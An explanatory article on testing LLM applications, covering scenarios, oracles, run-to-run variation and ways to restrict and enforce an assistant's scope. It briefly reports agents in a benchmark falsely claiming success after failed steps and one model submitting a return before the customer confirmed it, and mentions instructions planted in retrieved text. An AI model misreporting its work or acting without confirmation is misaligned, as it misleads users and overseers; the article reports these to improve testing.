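# Testing LLM applications with scenarios, prompt evaluation and human review

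## What is being tested, and why it takes scenarios

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Companies seldom give customers a bare model. They combine it with instructions, documents, filters and ordinary code to make an LLM application, such as a bank's help chat or a tool that summarises hospital reports. Testing the application means finding out whether the whole of it does the job its makers intend. Programmers usually test software by comparing its output with a specification, but for an LLM application most of that specification does not exist, and the output may change from one run to the next. Testers therefore choose situations, run the application in them and judge what it does. A scenario is one such test case, made up of a situation, the input or conversation it produces, and a statement of what counts as acceptable.

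In an invented example, an online shop that sells household appliances uses an assistant to answer questions about returns and issue refunds of up to $200. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, so a fault that occurs in one conversation in a hundred affects a hundred customers every week.

### The parts of an application

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a toaster has stopped working. An input filter screens the message for abusive or sensitive content. Other code then assembles the model's input: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions on tone, limits and forbidden topics), the conversation so far, and passages that a search component has fetched from the shop's returns policy. Adding fetched passages to the input is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order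 or pay a refund, and ordinary code carries out the request. An output filter screens the reply before the customer sees it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists much the same components and adds that in applications that act through tools, the output filter may also check each tool call before it runs.

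*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these parts into a shell of ordinary code, a layer that assembles the prompt, and the model. Conventional tests still work in the shell. For example, a test that gives the refund code an amount of $201 and expects a rejection needs no judgement about language. Behaviour becomes harder to predict closer to the model, and a fault in one layer can cause a failure in another. A formatting error in the shell can spoil the prompt, so that the model produces a bad answer although nothing is wrong with the model.

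This is the main reason a good result for the model does not carry over to the application. The shop's model may do very well on published exams, but no test of the model would show whether the search component fetched last year's returns policy or the input filter blocked a complaint about a toaster that caught fire.

Even when every part works, the same model performs very differently in different jobs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 test tasks in five simulated businesses, each with its own databases, tools and written policy, and ran the same models through all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.71% of attempts in retail and 49.95% in travel booking. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worse than Opus 5 in retail, at 76.33%, but much better in booking, at 68.12%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.62% in retail to 8.30% in car insurance.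 Longer policies and longer tasks may explain some of this, since a booking task takes about twice as many actions as a retail one. But they can't explain all of it, because insurance tasks need hardly more actions than retail tasks, and insurance had the lowest average of the five. Li and colleagues suspect that models are more familiar with standard shop work. A buyer who saw only the overall averages (66.50% for Opus 5, 65.36% for GPT-5.4) would not know that GPT-5.4 did much better in booking.

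A test result therefore applies to one particular assembly. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) draw the strict conclusion that changing the model, a setting or the prompt creates a new system under test.

### Many acceptable answers

In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. For a function that adds sales tax, the oracle is arithmetic. When a customer asks a returns assistant whether a kettle bought three weeks ago can still go back, several different replies may be right. The assistant could say "Yes, you have nine days left", give the closing date, or first ask whether the kettle has been used. But "30 days from purchase" and "30 days from delivery" differ by only one word, and one of them is false. A test that compares the reply with a model answer word for word will reject good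 replies, and a test that measures overlap will let bad ones through. The difficulty of deciding which replies are correct is called the test oracle problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness here as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers is acceptable and the range shifts with context and with who is asking.

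Even careful people sometimes write wrong reference answers. τ-bench is a well-known test in which a model plays a customer-service agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had to leave out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions in them. A model can also fail an evaluation as written despite finding a better solution for the user, as in a case mentioned in an Anthropic engineering post of January 2026.

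One partial solution, which Huo and colleagues take from conventional software testing, is metamorphic testing. It checks a relation between two outputs and needs no reference answer for either. If a tester rewords the kettle question, the customer's eligibility should stay the same; if the tester moves the purchase back a year, it should change. The method takes little effort, but an assistant that told every customer they were ineligible would pass the first check.

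Narrowing the question helps most. The shop's returns manager can say without much trouble what should happen to one customer with one order on one date, even though nobody can write a formula for all good answers about returns.

### Variation between runs

The second obstacle comes from how a model produces text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token it knows, and turns the scores into probabilities:

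p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The serving software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. T is the temperature, which the developer can often set. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. The model computes each new set of probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so one different token early on can lead to a completely different reply.

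LLM output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, although in theory it should be repeatable. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

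The cause is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with ones whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers who rent a model over the internet mostly cannot choose consistency over speed in this way, since, as *GYROval* (2026) notes, hosted services still do not guarantee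 identical output.

A model's output can vary between runs and still be correct every time. In the coding experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero produced between 6 and 11 versions of the program per experiment, and every version was correct. Agents that hold conversations and use tools succeed less consistently. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider lets users set it, and scored each task by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, as do five failures, because both are perfectly consistent. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, including the recent ones.

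Li and colleagues had each model attempt every task 20 times. Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts, but it solved 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of tasks at least once and 10.93% every time, so its results were inconsistent on about 78% of tasks. Some of this variation may come from the LLM that plays the customer in these tests, since its replies also vary, as real customers' replies do.

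Programmers call a test flaky if it can pass one day and fail the next with no change to the code, and they normally fix or discard it. In an LLM application, the product itself is flaky, so it makes sense to run each scenario several times and decide in advance how to combine the results. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that the rule for combining them should depend on the requirement. A strict requirement, such as a fixed data format, should hold in every run, while for politeness a majority of runs might be enough. The shop's rule "never refund more than $200" is clearly a strict requirement.

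### One scenario, from first message to verdict

Suppose the shop wants to know what happens when a customer has two recent orders. The tester starts with a copy of the shop's database in which Ms Tan has bought a kettle for $45 and a coffee machine for $129, both delivered twelve days ago. The coffee machine leaks and she wants her money back. In her opening message, which is fixed, she says only that something she ordered is broken and she would like a refund. She gives the order number and mentions the leak only if the assistant asks. Finally, the tester writes the checks, which the assistant never sees. The database must show one refund of $129 for the coffee machine and no other changes, and the assistant's closing reply must give the right amount.

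The test software then resets the database and sends the opening message. A simulated user, that is, an LLM with instructions to play Ms Tan, answers the assistant's questions. Tool calls run against the copy, so no money moves. The software stores every message and tool call in a trace, the full record of the run, and when the conversation ends it compares the database with its starting state and applies the checks. Li and colleagues, whose tasks follow this pattern, score each check 1 or 0 and multiply:

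V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

A single failed check makes the verdict zero.

The assistant might find the kettle first, refund $45, and then write that $129 for the coffee machine is on its way. The reply is courteous and gives the right amount, so the third check passes, but the first two fail. Anyone who read only the conversation would pass this run. Li and colleagues found that in about 10% of failed attempts, averaged over models, the agent made a change that went through but left the records wrong, and sometimes reported success. In about 80%, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked.

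### Testing the whole and testing the parts

The Ms Tan scenario is an output test, which checks only whether the end result is acceptable, without looking inside the application. Component testing examines the application's individual parts. IMDA describes two ways to do this. Testers can test a part alone, or run the application with and without that part and compare the results. The shop could send 50 questions to the search component and check whether it fetches the right pages of the policy. Or it could switch off the input filter, rerun its scenarios, and count how many honest complaints the filter had been blocking.

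Component tests help locate failures, but they can also expose a fault behind a correct answer. An assistant may give the right return period even though its search fetched an irrelevant document, because the model defaulted to 30 days, a common period. If the shop changes the period to 14 days, the same fault will produce a wrong answer.

In 2025, outside firms tested working LLM applications in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. One firm, Softserve, tested Changi General Hospital's application, which summarises medical reports and recommends a follow-up schedule for the patient. The obvious test compares the final output with what a medical expert would have written. Softserve added two more, according to AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot. One checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports against a correct list. The other ran those facts through the medical guideline's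 decision tree and compared the result with the application's recommendation. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, engineers know the error came after extraction. Both tests ran as plain scripts, without a judge model (an LLM used as a grader). They took extra work, which the foundation thinks is worthwhile mainly where the stakes are high.

Researchers differ on how far tests should check the route as well as the result. Huo and colleagues want tests to cover the whole sequence of steps, because many failures show up only there. Li and colleagues excluded tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, so that different valid routes could all earn credit. For the returns assistant, Li and colleagues' approach seems the better default, except where the shop has a rule about the route itself. The assistant can look up the order before or after it asks what is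 wrong, but paying a refund before confirming who the customer is would be a failure even if the customer turned out to be genuine.

### What testers did in Singapore

AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the pilot in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or headed for release, and the tester had to be external. In 12 of the 17 cases, a human was in the loop, standing between the application's output and its effect. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. An assistant that deals with customers and pays refunds without a human in the loop would have been in the minority on both counts.

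Testers used ready-made benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, in only 5 of the 17 projects, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. No published benchmark contains the answers in a company's own documents, so testers more often made their own tests. They simulated unusual situations in 10 projects, used data made for the particular application in 9, and attacked the application in 7, often combining methods. But 13 projects had trouble finding or generating test material. Most made do with a few hundred test cases, and many needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks.

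The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of how practitioners choose to test real applications, but it provides no evidence that their choices catch more faults than the alternatives. Much of its advice also comes from firms that sell testing. The pilot has continued since July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that the sandbox had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by 2026.

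IMDA drew on the pilot, and on comments from more than 60 companies, for its Starter Kit, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026. The guidelines are voluntary and deal mainly with testing before release. They set out three steps:

1. Identify: work out which risks matter for this application, how much testing they deserve, and what threshold the results must reach.
2. Test: run the tests, beginning with the application's outputs and moving on to its components.
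3. Assess: analyse the results, decide whether the application has reached the thresholds, and choose what to fix.

The kit covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts written to defeat the safeguards. IMDA sets no single pass mark, reasoning that a medical diagnosis tool and a general enquiry desk need different levels of accuracy. The kit is voluntary, but it may carry more weight than that suggests. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (April 2026) reports that a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, builds on it.

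The kit covers only part of what the appliance shop needs to test. It focuses on applications that produce text and leaves most of the testing of agents, which act through tools, to future versions. A refund paid against the wrong order fits none of its five risks well. The shop needs database checks to catch such an error, like those that caught the problem with Ms Tan's kettle.

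## Narrowing what the application is for

Customers ask a returns assistant about many things besides returns, including lost parcels, recipes and the weather. Before anyone can write useful scenarios, the shop has to decide which requests, users, data and actions the assistant should handle. The written statement of these decisions is the application's scope. A request that the assistant should decline or pass to someone else is out of scope, even if it is harmless.

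### The operational design domain

An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work. The ISO 34501 definition, quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A manufacturer might specify motorways in daylight without snow. Tests of the system then have to cover those conditions, and good results are not evidence that it works in any others. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

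Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf thinks it equally unproductive to begin by evaluating a general model for every conceivable task, and wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) similarly consider it practically impossible to describe all the inputs a general model might receive. But the makers of an application can define its target function (what it should do with an input) and its application domain (the inputs on which it should work). If the application helps people fix their internet connection, a cake recipe is outside the domain.

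The cake recipe is an easy case. It is harder to say what should happen when a customer writes that the internet has been down since the electrician came, which could be a connection fault or a wiring fault. A car's maker can list road types, and the car can look up its road on a map, but nobody can list everything people might mean or every way they might word it. Software therefore has to interpret a message before it can check whether the message is in scope, and the interpretation may be wrong.

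The difference is one of degree. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can enumerate every driving situation either, and a self-driving car needs AI just to recognise the vehicles around it. But some limits on a language application are exact. Mock and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model reads about a coin being turned over and works out which side is up. Its domain is texts with at most two turns, so a text with three is outside. The shop can check just as exactly whether a customer has logged in, what the product is and what it cost. It makes sense to define as much of the boundary as possible with exact limits like these, because ordinary code can check them.

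### Seven things to narrow

The obvious way to start narrowing an application is by task. hamel.dev's *Tame Complexity By Scoping LLM Evals* describes a chatbot at Sunday, a lawn-care company, whose conversations fell into about 40 topics. Five or six of them accounted for most conversations in any one season. The advice to Sunday was to concentrate its evaluation on those few and accept that the rest would be less polished. This narrows the testing, but the application still answers questions on the other topics. Narrowing the application as well would mean sending those questions elsewhere. Choosing the topics also requires records from more than one season, since Sunday's customers ask about frost in the fall, and in the spring they ask about sowing too early.

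The makers can also restrict who uses the application and which source documents it draws on. NIST, the US standards institute, did both when its cybersecurity centre built an internal chatbot to search the centre's own published guidance. Restricting the documents also improves security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a furniture retailer's chatbot. If it searches only the company's own documents, and no product reviews, outsiders have little chance of planting instructions in the text the model reads.

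Each language the shop drops saves a whole set of tests, because good answers in English are weak evidence about answers in Malay.

Restricting the form of input can eliminate some misunderstandings. If customers picked an order from a list of their purchases, Ms Tan could click on her coffee machine, and the assistant would not find the kettle first. Output can be free text, a template with blanks, or a single label from a short list. When fewer outputs are possible, testing is closer to simply comparing the output with the right answer. NIST's risk-management playbook contrasts open-ended public chatbots with a task-specific one that gives templated responses along a defined "user journey", and describes the second as easier to measure and manage.

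Finally, developers can limit which actions the application may take. The retail agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, may cancel or modify pending orders, return or exchange delivered ones, and change a customer's default address. An application cannot carry out an action without a tool for it, whatever the model writes. Limits on topics are weaker and need instructions, filters or other checks to enforce them.

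### Fixed responses behind a classifier

The makers can go furthest by restricting the model's output to a label. In this design, the LLM only recognises what kind of request has come in, and ordinary code or approved text answers it. Programmers call software that sorts inputs into categories a classifier. The AI Alliance's *Test-Driven Development*, a chapter in a testing guide for programmers, develops the design for a chatbot that takes patients' messages to a healthcare provider. The chatbot is a teaching example, and the guide warns against using it in real care. It works like this:

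1. A patient writes, "I'm out of Prozac. Can I get a refill?"
2. The LLM returns a short record containing the label "refill-request" and the name of the drug.
3. Code looks up the approved reply for that label, inserts the drug's name and sends the reply, which promises an answer within the next business day.
4. Messages that fit no known category get the label "other". Code sends a fixed reply saying that the provider will respond later, or passes the message to a more capable model.

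In its first trial, the AI Alliance had the model write the approved reply. It tried two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.2 3B, on five wordings of a refill request and three other messages, with one real drug and one called "miracle drug". The models nearly always gave the expected reply, apart from trivial differences such as a capital letter in "Prozac". Adding examples of refill requests to the system prompt made little difference. Eight handwritten messages are weak evidence, and the AI Alliance calls its set "not at all comprehensive". It then suggests having the model return only the label and the drug's name. The approved replies can be kept in a configuration file, where staff can change them without editing the prompt, and a German version of the service can use a German file.

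The design makes testing easier because a tester can compare each label with the expected one, and a person who knows the policy can read each approved reply once. Suppose the shop sends its assistant 100 differently worded refund requests, and 96 get the right label, three get "other" and one gets "return status". The three customers labelled "other" would wait for a member of staff, and the last would receive an accurate reply about return status, which they did not ask about. The shop can count these errors separately and allow more delays than irrelevant replies.

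The design is also harder to attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who call it the action-selector pattern, compare the LLM to a "switch" that chooses among predefined actions. The results of those actions never go back to the model, so instructions hidden in a fetched document cannot redirect it. A customer's own message might still trick the model into choosing the wrong action, but only from the predefined list. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue more generally in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the inner workings of a learned model are too opaque to justify great confidence in it. Engineers should therefore rely on it as little as possible and guard it with simpler parts that they can check by conventional means.

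Some of the work still depends on the model interpreting the message correctly. If the shop's assistant labels Ms Tan's request "refund" but picks her kettle order when she meant the coffee machine, she gets $45 for the wrong item. Code can confirm that the order is hers and costs less than $200, but not that it is the one she meant.

The approved replies also cover only the questions somebody foresaw. Code can calculate the last day for returning a kettle and put the date into a template, but a person or a model writing freely has to judge whether a kettle that boils but whistles counts as faulty. Wampler (2026), in *Lessons Learned Writing Unit Tests for Chatbots*, suggests that a first version could only classify each message and route it to the right person or system. That seems sensible, since the shop would learn what customers ask before letting a model answer them. Wampler, in *How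 Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?*, acknowledges that the many other possible queries still need design and testing.

### A scope for the returns assistant

The written policy for the retail agent in τ²-Bench is a useful pattern because it separates two responses to requests that the agent should not fulfil. The agent must deny a request that is against the policy, and transfer the customer to a human if the request is beyond the actions available to it. A scope for the appliance shop could read:

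> The assistant helps logged-in customers, in English, with their own orders for small kitchen appliances, vacuum cleaners and irons. It handles four types of request: whether an item can be returned, how to return it, the status of a return, and refunds. It relies only on the current returns policy and the customer's order record. It accepts typed messages, but not photos or voice. It replies in short text messages, and any date or amount it gives must match the policy and the order record. It may look up orders, and it may pay refunds of up to $200 once the customer has confirmed the item and the amount. It declines requests that the returns policy rules out. It passes everything else to staff, including every report of injury, fire or electric shock, even if the customer also wants a refund.

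The paragraph sets a limit on each of the seven things, and a tester can turn most of its sentences directly into checks. Ordinary code can enforce the limits on login, product group and refund amount, but recognising a report of an electric shock requires interpreting the message.

### From 1,920 kinds of case to 60

Counting the cases shows how much a narrower scope reduces the testing. Suppose the shop originally wanted the assistant to handle 12 types of request, 8 product groups and 4 languages, and that customers' situations fall into 5 groups.

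| | Before | After | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request types | 12 | 4 | eligibility, how to return, return status, refund |
| Product groups | 8 | 3 | small kitchen appliances, vacuum cleaners, irons |
| Customer situations | 5 | 5 | changed mind, faulty item, damaged on arrival, wrong item, missing parts |
| Languages | 4 | 1 | English |
| Combinations | 1,920 | 60 | |

Any request type can occur with any product, situation and language, so there are 12 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 1,920 combinations before narrowing and 4 × 3 × 5 × 1 = 60 after. Cutting the request types by a factor of 3, the products by 2⅔ and the languages by 4 makes the total 32 times smaller. The number of situations stays at five because the shop cannot choose what goes wrong with an order.

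Most projects in the Singapore pilot had about 300 test cases. With that many, the shop could try fewer than one in six of the original 1,920 combinations, but it could try each of the 60 five times.

Each of the 60 combinations is a kind of case that covers an unlimited number of possible messages. One kind is a refund request in English for a faulty small kitchen appliance. A customer might write "my kettle is dead", "it trips the fuse every time", or "I bought this for my mother and she's gone back to using a pan". Even if a message had just five parts (a greeting, the product, the fault, the date and the request) and there were only ten ways to word each, there would be 10⁵, or 100,000, different opening messages of this one kind.

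Cases of the same kind can also differ in their facts. A customer may have bought the kettle 29 days ago or 31, and may have one recent order or two. Ms Tan's leaking coffee machine is the same kind of case as a broken toaster that is its owner's only order, but an assistant could easily get the toaster right and the coffee machine wrong. The count depends on which distinctions the shop thought to make. It helps testers notice when they have left out a whole kind of case, but passing one case does not show that the assistant can handle every case of that kind.

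### What a narrow scope costs

Every request the scope excludes becomes work for somebody else or goes unanswered. If the new scope excludes one in ten of the assistant's 10,000 weekly conversations, staff have 1,000 more to handle each week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a strict version of the furniture chatbot that accepts only messages similar to those on an approved list. This version would block harmless requests the developers had not thought of.

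Narrowing the application may also hurt the same people every time. In the shop's count, dropping three languages removes more testing than any other cut, but the customers who speak those languages lose the service. Khlaaf includes language among the protected characteristics that a risk assessment should consider, alongside age, disability and race.

Some requests fall at the edge of an application's scope. The AI Alliance later added a third label to its chatbot, "emergency", for patients who should stop typing and call 911. *The Healthcare ChatBot Example Application and Exercises* describes how the AI Alliance had an LLM write labeled test messages and then had the same model rate each message-label pair from 1 to 5. All 108 pairs in the refill file got the top rating, but 23 of the 191 in the emergency file did not, mostly because the model rated the messages as not clearly describing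 a real emergency. A model's ratings of its own work are weak evidence, and they do not give an error rate for the chatbot. Still, it is worrying that the lower ratings clustered around the emergency label, where a mistake could do the most harm.

The shop has a similar border case. "My kettle gave me a shock, can I send it back?" is both a refund request and a safety report. A filter that makes one yes-or-no decision per message must let the whole message through or block it. The shop's written scope settles this by sending every report of a shock to staff. Other border cases will need their own decisions, and writing these into the scope is better than leaving each tester to guess.

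### Errors inside the scope

Narrowing an application's purpose does not prevent wrong answers to the questions that remain. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the stated policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

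Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for all information on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

An airline's support chatbot is meant to handle fares and refunds, so a narrower scope would not have helped unless it excluded bereavement fares. Testers might have caught the error with a single scenario in which a customer who has already flown asks for the bereavement rate and the acceptable answer is no.

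The case probably was not a failure of generative AI, though people often cite it as one. The tribunal received no evidence about how the chatbot worked. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an Air Canada spokesperson saying it was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that it may have given scripted replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, fixed responses were part of the problem. A wrong approved reply goes to every customer who asks, whereas an LLM that writes freely may get the rule wrong in only some conversations. Somebody has to check each approved reply against the policy, and again whenever the policy changes.

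Newer chatbots have made similar errors. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave answers that conflicted with the city's policies, even on basic topics, according to MITRE (2024), a US research organisation.

Permitted actions can go wrong in the same way. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes a τ²-Bench task in which a customer asks to return an office chair, then decides to exchange it instead. Both requests are within the agent's scope. One model, LoopTool-8B, submitted the return before the customer had confirmed it. This changed the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and only delivered orders can be exchanged. The model then tried to cancel the return but had no tool for that, so it transferred the customer to a human.

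## Keeping the application within its scope

The shop's written scope has no effect until somebody builds it into the assistant. The limit on topics is the hardest to enforce, because a general model will write a recipe or explain a tenancy agreement if a customer asks, unless something prevents it. Developers can instruct the model, screen requests before they reach it, retrain it, monitor its internal activity or check its replies. With any of these methods, the assistant can still answer requests outside its scope or refuse requests within it.

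### Measuring both errors

A tester needs both in-scope and out-of-scope requests. The acceptance rate is the share of in-scope requests that the application answers. The refusal rate is the share of out-of-scope requests that it declines or passes on. If the shop sends 200 in-scope requests and the assistant turns away 10, the acceptance rate is 95%. If the assistant answers 8 of 100 out-of-scope requests, the refusal rate is 92%. Neither rate means much alone, because an assistant that refused every request would have a refusal rate of 100% but be useless.

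To test how an application handles out-of-scope requests, IMDA's Starter Kit suggests a list of irrelevant requests, each paired with a refusal as the expected output. If the application always declines with the same text, code can check for an exact match. If the wording varies, a judge model can decide whether a reply is a refusal, though judge models make mistakes too. The kit also recommends requests that sound related but are still out of scope, such as asking a flight-booking application to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket. The appliance shop would learn more from asking about a washing machine, which is outside its three product groups, or requesting a refund on a neighbour's order than from asking about the weather.

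A request can also be on topic but have no answer in the application's documents. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tests how a model handles such requests. It turns a set of documents into questions and answers, removes the information needed for an answer, and checks whether the model answers anyway. The shop could remove the paragraph on missing parts from its returns policy, then ask about missing parts to see whether the assistant confidently makes up a policy.

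### Five ways to enforce a scope

The easiest method is to state the scope in the system prompt. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) used a two-sentence prompt that named the permitted task and told the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The model receives this instruction as text in its input, alongside whatever the customer writes, and the model itself is unchanged.

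A separate input classifier labels each request as in or out of scope before the main model processes it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) points out that developers can update the classifier without retraining the main model. Training it requires examples of off-topic requests, but nobody can list them all, and developers often have no real ones before release. The paper's solution is to generate examples with an LLM. The application need not refuse every request labeled out of scope. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful requests that leaves the next step to the application, which might block the request, ask the user to clarify, or send the request to a person.

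Off-topic queries are hard to classify. *Fence* (2026) compares a small classifier, trained for one company's application, with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 on 200 queries, of which 46 were off-topic. It measures macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the on-topic and off-topic groups equal weight. The small classifier scored 0.66. GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, barely above the score of about 0.44 that a filter would get by letting every query through. The small classifier caught off-topic queries, but it also blocked enough legitimate ones that its accuracy was 76%, no better than the 77% achieved with no filter. The same approach scored 0.92 at detecting prompts that try to hijack the application, so the difficulty seems to lie in the topic boundary.

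Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Each example pairs an in-scope request with a good answer or an out-of-scope request with a refusal, and training makes these outputs more probable. A variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both an answer and a refusal for each request. The answer is marked as better if the request is in scope, and the refusal if it is out of scope.

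A probe reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Yunis and colleagues averaged each layer's lists over the tokens of a request, joined the averages from all the layers, and trained a small neural network to use the result to accept or reject the request. Developers need access to the model's internals to do this, so they can rarely use a probe with a rented model.

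Circuit Breakers, a method first designed to stop dangerous answers, retrains the model so that an off-topic request derails it. Let r_old be the model's internal activity on a request before training and r_new the activity afterwards. For in-scope requests, training keeps the two close by minimising

‖r_new − r_old‖²

For out-of-scope requests, it minimises

max(0, cos(r_new, r_old))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the activity on off-topic requests away from anything the model could use to write a sensible answer. Instead, the model often repeats a single word. A shop that used this method would need code to detect the gibberish and replace it with a polite refusal.

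### How the methods compare

Yunis and colleagues tested all of these except the separate classifier, on small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took most of their requests from a large public collection of language tasks. They typically used 2,048 requests that the model should accept and 2,048 that it should reject. Every method also used the system prompt.

In one experiment with the model Mistral-7B, the accept set covered six language tasks, including summarising news and judging whether a film review was positive. The reject set contained maths problems and questions about what a described program would compute. The test also included kinds of request found in neither set, such as biology questions and recipes. A second experiment swapped the accept and reject sets.

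| Method | In-scope requests refused | Off-topic requests refused: kinds seen in training | Off-topic requests refused: new kinds | New kinds refused, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 93% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 64% |

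The system prompt alone let through more than half of the new kinds of request. Fine-tuning worked very well on the kinds included in training but poorly on new ones. It also nearly doubled the quality of in-scope answers, by a rough automatic measure, because it trained the model on those tasks too. The probe caught almost all out-of-scope requests but refused about one legitimate request in five. These results are averages over a few categories, and some vary widely between categories.

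Fine-tuning did better on new kinds of request after the swap, when the refused examples came from six categories instead of two. The accepted tasks had changed too, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Yunis and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, adding categories of refused request but keeping the total at 2,048 examples. Fine-tuning became much stronger as the number of categories grew, and Circuit Breakers had its advantage when there were few.

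The likely reason is that a model that has only seen maths requests refused can learn to refuse maths, rather than everything outside its own tasks. The number of examples mattered much less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. A shop collecting examples of requests to refuse should therefore prioritise variety over quantity, including, for example, requests for a poem or legal advice and questions about a washing machine or a parcel from another shop.

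Near misses are also worth including. Yunis and colleagues trained a model to summarise news and refuse to summarise anything else. All the trained methods did well when the refused examples included other kinds of summary.

They advise starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless variety is low, because Circuit Breakers is hard to tune and small changes in training length cause large swings in the results. Circuit Breakers does hold up better against users who try to get around the limits. The system prompt and plain fine-tuning did badly in tests of such attempts, and no method came close to perfect.

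### Learning the boundary from in-scope requests alone

A new application may have plenty of examples of what it should answer and few of what it shouldn't. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tried to build a gate from in-scope text only. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads an in-scope text, and a separate tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks each layer's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as company earnings.
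2. The gate discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest in each layer.
3. Over many in-scope texts, it counts how often a feature in one layer goes with each feature in the next, and turns the counts into probabilities.
4. A new request gets a score according to how improbable its own transitions are.
5. Requests that score above a chosen threshold count as out of scope.

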